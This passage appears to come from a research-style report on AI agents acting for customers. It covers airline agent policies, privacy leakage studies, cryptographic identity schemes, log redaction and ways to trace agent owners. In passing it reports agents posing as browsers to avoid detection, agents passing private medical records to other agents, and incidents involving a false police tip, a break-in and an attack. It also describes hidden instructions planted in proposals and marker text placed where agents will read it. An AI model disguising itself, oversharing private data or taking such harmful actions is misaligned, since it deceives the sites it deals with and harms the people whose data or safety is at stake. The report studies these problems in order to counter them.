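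Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, has said that the airline can identify agents when they approach, as Shaikh reported in *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take 'Nuanced' Approach to AI Agents*. Delta's visitor data can't confirm this, because any agent it missed would be recorded as a person. With Delta's permission, an outside researcher could test the claim by sending some agents that identify themselves truthfully, some that pose as browsers and some that use another agent's name, then counting how many of each get through.

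Developers' own documents fill few of these gaps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 leading agents from public information and correspondence with their developers, and found that most developers share little about safety, evaluations and effects on society.

### What sites do about it

United Airlines announced a ban on unauthorized AI agents on 11 November 2026. Its new terms require agents to have written permission before they use its website or app, even when the customer has shared a password and is watching, according to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*. The ban also covers bookings through travel agencies, and United says it will cancel bookings that agents make. Customers can still use AI to research flights elsewhere.

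United's stated reasons for banning AI agents from booking flights are leaked passwords, unintended purchases and the rule that passengers must confirm their bags contain nothing dangerous. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* quotes an analyst who thinks United also wants to avoid another powerful intermediary and the cost of answering automated searches. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has made a similar point about middlemen. Better verification would address the concern about passwords, but it wouldn't give United a reason to share its customers with an intermediary.

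Delta answers agents that look up fares, but for anything more it relies on knowing the customer. "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is," said Delta's CEO, Ed Bastian, adding that the airline would allow only what it knows she wants, such as checking in. United, which has the same regulator, considers check-in by an agent a possible breach of federal rules.

Other companies are split too. Southwest lets customers search for flights in ChatGPT but finish the purchase on its own site. Walmart has partnered with Muse, and Expedia and Booking work with OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*.

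Delta's policy probably produces better information than a ban, which is easiest to enforce against agents that declare themselves and so rewards those that pose as browsers. Letting declared agents do something useful, such as compare fares, gives their developers a reason to be honest. The site still needs to check separately that the customer has authorized the agent before any money moves.

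## Privacy: what identifiers, logs and proofs disclose

Delta limits an agent to what the airline knows the customer wants, which works only because it knows the customer. Most of the other mechanisms also disclose something about the traveller or the hotel, often more than the booking requires.

### Requests that reveal a purpose

Advertisers and data brokers have tracked people across websites for years. Flanagan argues that agents could make this tracking far more revealing, because an agent's requests can show what somebody wants to achieve, under what constraints, and which decisions they are willing to delegate. Flanagan contrasts a list of visits to airline websites, which reveals little, with an instruction to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a set amount and gets the person to a job interview without their employer finding out.

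The privacy risk comes from linkability, the possibility of connecting separate actions to the same agent or person. Suppose an agent service has 8 million users, and three companies each learn one fact about the same traveller. A hotel learns which city they will visit that week (true of 1 user in 20), an airline learns of a medical need (1 in 500), and a restaurant learns of a diet (1 in 10). Separately, these facts fit 400,000, 16,000 and 800,000 people. If the agent showed all three companies the same key, they could combine their records. If the traits are independent, together they fit 1 user in 20 × 500 × 10 = 100,000, or 80 people. A recruiter who knows that the traveller has an interview that week (1 in 100) would reduce the 80 to about one.

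More precisely, 0.8 is the average number of other users who match by coincidence, so there is about a 45% chance that nobody else does. Adding a fact that is true of 1 user in 10 raises that chance to 92%. Real traits are often correlated, so more users would match. But the companies may not need to narrow anything down, because the hotel learns the traveller's name at check-in and the shared key links that name to the other three records.

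### Who learns what

| Mechanism | What it can disclose | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|
| One key shown to every site | That the same agent dealt with a hotel, a clinic and a recruiter | Any sites that compare records |
| A central registry that confirms each agent's status | Who dealt with whom, and when | The registry's operator |
| A delegation token with a purpose and limits | Why the traveller is buying, and how much they could spend | Every service that receives the token |
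| A log shared by several companies | Prices and terms, or at least the number and timing of deals | The other members and the log's operator |

Indicio, which sells credentials for agents, makes the first two points in a webinar that Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes. It adds that the company running a central list could charge for every check, and that if the list goes down, the agents that depend on it stop working. Indicio sells a competing product, but these weaknesses follow from the design of a central list.

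In the earlier delegation example, the authorisation server kept the traveller's 400-dollar limit from the restaurant but still saw the limit, the purpose and every helper. If the purpose had been "travel to a job interview", that detail would have reached every service in the chain unless the server removed it.

Ordinary links can also identify a customer. Marketing emails often contain links with a code that identifies the recipient, and an agent that opens such a link may pass on the code. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) found that OpenAI's and xAI's services kept all such codes in web addresses, while Anthropic's removed some tracking codes and kept others. In the tests, no customer received another customer's personalised page. The tests covered only the companies' APIs, and left out cookies and consumer apps.

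### How much agents leak

In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what an observer can infer from an agent's requests. They created 1,000 synthetic people with 17 traits each, and agents used real online tools to carry out travel, health, shopping and career tasks for them. A language model was then asked to guess every trait from only the tool calls and their results.

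| What the model saw | Traits guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 18.0% |
| The calls that one server received | 24.2% |
| All the calls in one task | 26.3% |
| The calls from four linked tasks | 32.8% |

The model guessed citizenship correctly 58% of the time and religion 50% of the time, partly by relying on which answers are common. In 16,000 attempts, it recovered only 34 exact names, one phone number and no email addresses. The agents' requests revealed more than the results they got back, and the names and order of the calls alone didn't help the model guess. An agent might therefore leak less by sending the hotel a vague request and filtering the answers itself, although Duan and colleagues haven't tested such defences.

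The gains over guessing are modest, and the users were synthetic, so real people may leave more clues or fewer. But profiling is cheap, at about 46 dollars for all 4,000 tasks, or just over a cent each. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) shows that somebody who sees only which sites an agent contacts, and the size and timing of its traffic, can infer the user's request and some of their traits. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) explains that agents leak in this way because they choose their next search partly from private information about the task, so their visible choices reflect that information.

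Agents also volunteer information. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents the memories of fictional people, with about 147 personal details each, and had them talk through tasks such as negotiating with a landlord. They set up 4,410 combinations of two people and a task. Leakage was up to three times as high in six-turn conversations as in a single turn. Models that shared more of what the task needed also shared more of what they should have withheld. Llama 3.1 8B shared 25% of the necessary details and 0.8% of the inappropriate ones, while a small Qwen model with reasoning shared 41% and 4.0%. All seven models that led the conversations were open-weight and had at most 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better.

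*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) found higher rates among agents that work together. Across 4,979 runs, messages between agents contained private details that the task didn't require in 68.8% of cases, compared with 27.2% for the final answers. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation with no unnecessary private details, but had sent another agent the patient's complete medical record. The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and belonged to one system, so the figure measures unnecessary sharing within that system. Similar messages to another company's agent would disclose private details to an outsider.

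### A different identifier for each site

The simplest defence against linking is to give each site its own identifier:

1. The traveller's software keeps one secret number.
2. For each site, it combines the secret with the site's address and derives a key from the result.
3. The hotel sees the same key on every visit, so it can keep a history.
4. A second hotel sees a different key, and nobody without the secret can connect the two.

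The drawback is that a cheat banned by one hotel arrives at the next with a clean record, and could also choose a new secret and return to the first hotel as a stranger. Honest agents can't carry a good reputation between sites, and the operator of a ratings registry can't tell that fifty reviewers are one person.

A credential could prevent some of this if an issuer gave each person only one and the software had to prove that it derived the key it uses with a hotel from that credential. The hotel's ban would then hold, and each person could rate a hotel only once, but the issuer would have to check everyone's identity at the start. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that one-account-per-person rules don't carry over simply to agents, whose uniqueness would have to depend on their model, operator and capabilities. A traveller may have good reasons to run several agents, so it makes more sense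 to apply the limit to the person. Hotels still couldn't warn one another about a guest.

An agent that switches to a new key can still reveal information about its user. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, ran six agent products on their own test website. A simple classifier used the timing of requests, technical details of the connection, and how each agent clicked and typed to tell all six apart from each other, from people and from ordinary crawlers with 100% accuracy. It identified the product rather than the user, which reveals little about somebody who shares a product with 8 million others but could single out a person who built their own agent. Payment cards and delivery addresses can also link visits. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) recommends separate identifiers for each context, but warns that better AI may link even those.

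### Proving one fact at a time

Selective disclosure means proving one fact from a credential without revealing the rest. A common method uses hashes:

1. The issuer writes down the traveller's details, adds a long random number to each, and hashes each pair.
2. It signs the list of hashes.
3. To prove their nationality, the traveller's agent sends the hotel the signed list, the nationality and its random number.
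4. The hotel hashes those two items, finds the result on the list and checks the signature.

The random numbers keep the other details secret. Without them, the hotel could hash all of the roughly 36,500 birth dates in a century and see which hash matches one on the list.

The signed list is the same each time, so hotels can use it to link visits. The issuer can instead give the agent many copies with different random numbers, each to be used once. An issuer that keeps a record of the copies could still match them with the hotels' records.

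A zero-knowledge credential removes that link as well. Otsuka and colleagues describe how someone can prove they hold a valid credential without revealing its data. The agent proves that an accepted issuer signed a credential whose birth date is at least 18 years ago, without showing the signature or the date. Two such proofs share nothing that hotels could use to match them. x401 supports both this method and selective disclosure, according to Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization*.

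If a hotel can't tell whether two proofs come from the same credential, it can't recognise a guest it has banned or notice that fifty agents share one borrowed credential. Cancelling a stolen credential is also harder because the hotel never sees a serial number to look up, so the agent has to prove that its credential is not on the issuer's list of cancelled ones. Adding a separate key for each site lets the hotel enforce bans again, but also lets it link a guest's visits to that hotel.

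When an agent proves a fact about its user, cryptography cannot hide that fact from whoever checks the proof. Proving that the user belongs to a group that includes 1 user in 500 narrows down who the user is exactly as much as stating it openly would. Hotels therefore also have to ask for less, for example whether a guest needs a step-free room instead of whether they have a disability.

### Hashes in place of records

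Companies that share a log can publish only hashes and keep the records themselves. But a hash of a predictable record is easy to reverse. With 365 dates, 1,000 whole-dollar prices and two cancellation terms, a hotel has only 730,000 possible offers, which an ordinary computer can hash in about a second. Each record therefore needs a random number hashed with it, as in a credential.

Even if a log contains only hashes, rivals can count the entries and see when business is slow. Hashes also prevent an auditor from searching the records for patterns. For example, a list of hashes would not have revealed that sellers in the second-hand market Wang and colleagues simulated were promising the same item to several buyers. A hash is also no longer useful as proof if everybody who holds the original record deletes it.

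Another approach is to share the log with the names removed, but the log can still reveal whose request it records, and it can lose details needed to repair a fault. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, simulated 240 agent runs, most with a fault such as delivering another customer's records. An outside program used each log to propose a repair, while an attacker with a list of 32 customers tried to work out whose request it was.

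| Version of the log | Faulty runs with a correct final output | Customers identified by name matching |
|---|---|---|
| Standard redaction of emails, keys and similar patterns | 140 of 210 | 225 of 240 |
| Results of comparisons only | 210 of 210 | 0 of 240 |
| Made-up names, consistent within one run | 210 of 210 | 0 of 240 |

Redaction removed the evidence that the records belonged to the wrong customer, but left in encoded identifiers that the filter missed. Made-up names let the outsider compare the customer who asked with the customer the records belong to. In the version with comparisons, the company's software makes that comparison and reports the result, for example that none of the records belongs to the customer who asked. In a separate test, a second repair program succeeded in all 42 faulty runs with made-up names and in 39 with comparisons.

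Neither version was anonymous, because an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify 97 of the 240 customers, whichever of the 15 versions the company shared. Removing the counts from the version with comparisons stopped this attack without affecting the first program's repairs. The data were synthetic, and the made-up names covered the same formats that the attack searched for, so the zeros are close to a best case.

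### How long to keep records, and who may read them

Deleting records after a fixed time limits what a thief, a curious employee or a government can obtain. Keeping them is risky because they can contain credentials. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found 62 different access keys for online services in published sessions of real users.

But deletion destroys evidence of misconduct that takes a long time to notice. A 90-day limit would have preserved the transcript of the false police tip, which Anthropic found after 72 days, but not that of the January break-in, found after about seven months. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that some harms appear only after an agent has stopped running, which is an argument for keeping records longer.

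A company can also keep records but restrict who reads them. Chan and colleagues distinguish between how detailed the information is, which can range from statistics to records that name people, and how many records a reader may see. They suggest giving readers the minimum they need, and names only if they show a compelling need or get a third party's approval. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that keeping everything doesn't guarantee a useful record. For example, a booking log may contain a technical call but not show whether the traveller saw the final price and cancellation terms. The paper recommends retention rules, limits on what records can be used for, and a way to extract the minimum evidence for a dispute.

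Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, designed a way to trace an agent that normally reveals nothing about its owner:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body places a distinctive piece of text, such as an unusual reference number, where the agent will read it.
3. The agent passes the text to its language model, so it appears in the records of the company that hosts the model.
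4. The authorised body asks that company to search a short period for the text.
5. The company finds the session and the account behind it, and can warn the owner, stop the agent or respond to a court order.

The search found every reference number placed in a conversation when the owner did nothing to hide. Chocron and colleagues replaced the exact text with subtler signals for owners who filter what their agents read, but these signals also matched innocent material. One setting found 97% of marked web pages but wrongly matched 10.6% of unmarked ones. At that rate, a search of 1,000 unrelated sessions would flag about 106. A stricter setting reduced false matches to 2.0% and found 86% of the marked pages. A match can therefore be a reason to investigate but shouldn't by itself lead to a penalty.

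The method cannot trace agents whose owners run the model themselves. It also requires the model company to keep records that identify accounts, so the privacy of millions of users depends on the company refusing improper requests for them. Victims cannot identify the owner themselves and have to wait for the authorised body to do it.

### Attested software that reads secrets

Attestation hardware can prove what software ran and also keep data from the host, so software can check two parties' secrets and release only the answer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) presents a design for such a system for public agencies that use AI to help assess research proposals. The agency wants to hide its model and scoring rules so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. Applicants want proof that the agency used the approved rules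 on the proposal they submitted.

1. The agency publishes hashes of the approved model, scoring rules and instructions in a public log.
2. Software hashes the proposal, removes hidden text that might contain instructions to the model, and hashes the cleaned version.
3. A trusted execution environment loads the model and the rules, and the hardware signs a measurement of them.
4. The model scores the proposal inside that environment.
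5. The environment signs a bundle that contains the scores, the hashes, the measurement and the time.
6. An auditor compares the bundle with the published hashes, without seeing the model or the rules.

This proves which rules the agency applied but not that they were fair. Applicants cannot read the rules to check for bias, so somebody they trust has to review them in private. Bicakci also warns of a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the list of approved versions itself. The paper presents a design and reports no working system or measured delay.

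In the hotel case, running a program like Cognizant's Arbiter this way would hide the traveller's limit and the hotel's lowest price even from whoever operates the program. Repeated questions could still reveal either figure. For example, the hotel could find any whole-dollar limit up to 512 dollars from nine yes-or-no answers, because each answer halves the range, so the program has to limit the number of attempts. A flaw in the hardware could also expose the secrets, as with the proxy for web calls.

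### The case for traceable agents

One argument for making every agent traceable to a person or company is that agents can harm people who never agreed to deal with them. Hugging Face detected and contained the July 2026 attack but could not trace it to OpenAI from the traffic. Chocron and colleagues point out that the connection emerged only when the two companies' investigations came together. One operator can run many agents at once, and a scam agent can talk to hundreds of people who each see only a friendly stranger. Police can investigate such cases one at a time, but not as fast as agents create them. Traceability also helps users disown actions they never authorised, as in Indicio's example of an agent that spends 120,000 airline miles overnight.

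Customers' anonymity can also protect companies from lawsuits. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Private Again*, explain that a customer who sues for discrimination under American law typically has to show that a seller treated similar people outside her group better. If every customer is an anonymous agent, no records exist to show this. She needs evidence to make her claim plausible, but can't obtain it until she has filed a plausible claim. Exempting anonymous agents from the rules that make banks identify customers would also encourage money laundering.

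### The case for anonymous agents

Mukherjee and Chang also make the strongest case for letting agents buy anonymously. Today, buying a book on a stigmatised illness links the buyer's search, name, card and home address, and sellers use such profiles to set prices and choose what to show people. An agent could buy the book with a single-use card and have it sent to a parcel locker. The seller then couldn't charge more by postcode or steer customers by race, because it wouldn't know who was buying. This protection doesn't depend on the seller's goodwill or on a court case years later.

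Mukherjee and Chang say that a shop that bans anonymous agents makes people identify themselves to take part in commerce. They compare this to the pass laws that required free Black Americans to carry papers before the Civil War. The comparison is stretched, since a customer can usually shop elsewhere, but it would fit better if nearly every shop adopted the same rule. Mukherjee and Chang also expect wealthy and technically skilled people to get private agents first, leaving everyone else more exposed, and propose public subsidies for such agents.

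The people with the most to lose from disclosure are often not hiding wrongdoing. Flanagan mentions people who use an agent because of a disability, are looking for work without telling their current clients, or are managing an illness. People without accepted identity papers could not have an agent under a strict identity rule.

Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that monitoring agents could concentrate power. Agents may be easier to watch than people, because a few companies run them and see everything they do. A handful of firms also provide most of the computing, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. If useful services accepted only agents from certified companies, people would have to use those companies even if they kept excessive logs or served minority languages badly. Whoever runs a registry of agents would have similar power, and could watch every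 check, raise the fee or remove a critic's agent. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards, free issuers modeled on Let's Encrypt, and identifier requirements only for high-risk services.

The case for anonymity assumes an ideal that real agents don't meet. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that the protection fails if an address, a payment or a device links the purchases. Experiments by Duan and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues suggest that this will happen often, and that the request itself can hint at religion or nationality. Traceability rarely requires the hotel to know who the traveller is, since a trusted third party can hold the name, as Chan and colleagues proposed. For most bookings, a proof of authority, a key specific to the hotel and a sealed link to a responsible person would give both sides most of what they want.

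### Conflicts that cryptography can settle

| Conflict | What cryptography can provide | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel wants proof of authority, and the traveller doesn't want to give a name | A zero-knowledge credential | Which issuers to accept, and what to offer people who have none |
| The hotel wants to keep out a cheat, and guests don't want tracking | One key per person for each hotel | Whether a ban at one hotel should apply at others |
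| The hotel must know that a credential is still valid, and the registry shouldn't see the booking | A signed list of cancelled credentials that hotels download in full | Who may cancel a credential, and how the owner can appeal |
| An auditor must detect altered records, and the companies have secrets | Hashes with random numbers, or attested software | Who may order the companies to open the records |
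| Police must find the owner of a harmful agent, and other owners want privacy | An encrypted identity that several parties must agree to open | Which harms justify opening it, and whose courts count |

In each row, the middle column shows how to remove a disclosure that neither side needs. The right-hand column lists disagreements about who should know, and cryptographers could build a system to suit either answer. For example, hotels could share a list of banned guests without revealing any names, but a guest banned by mistake at one hotel would then be turned away by all of them.

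The last row is the hardest. Three organisations could each hold part of the key to a traveller's sealed identity, so that any two must agree before anyone can open it. This would stop a single corrupt registry from opening it alone, but somebody has to choose the three organisations and tell them which requests to honour. A government that persecutes a religious minority may have courts that issue formally valid orders. If the organisations comply with every such order, travellers are protected from curious hotels but not from that government. If they refuse foreign orders, a fraudster can escape by moving abroad.
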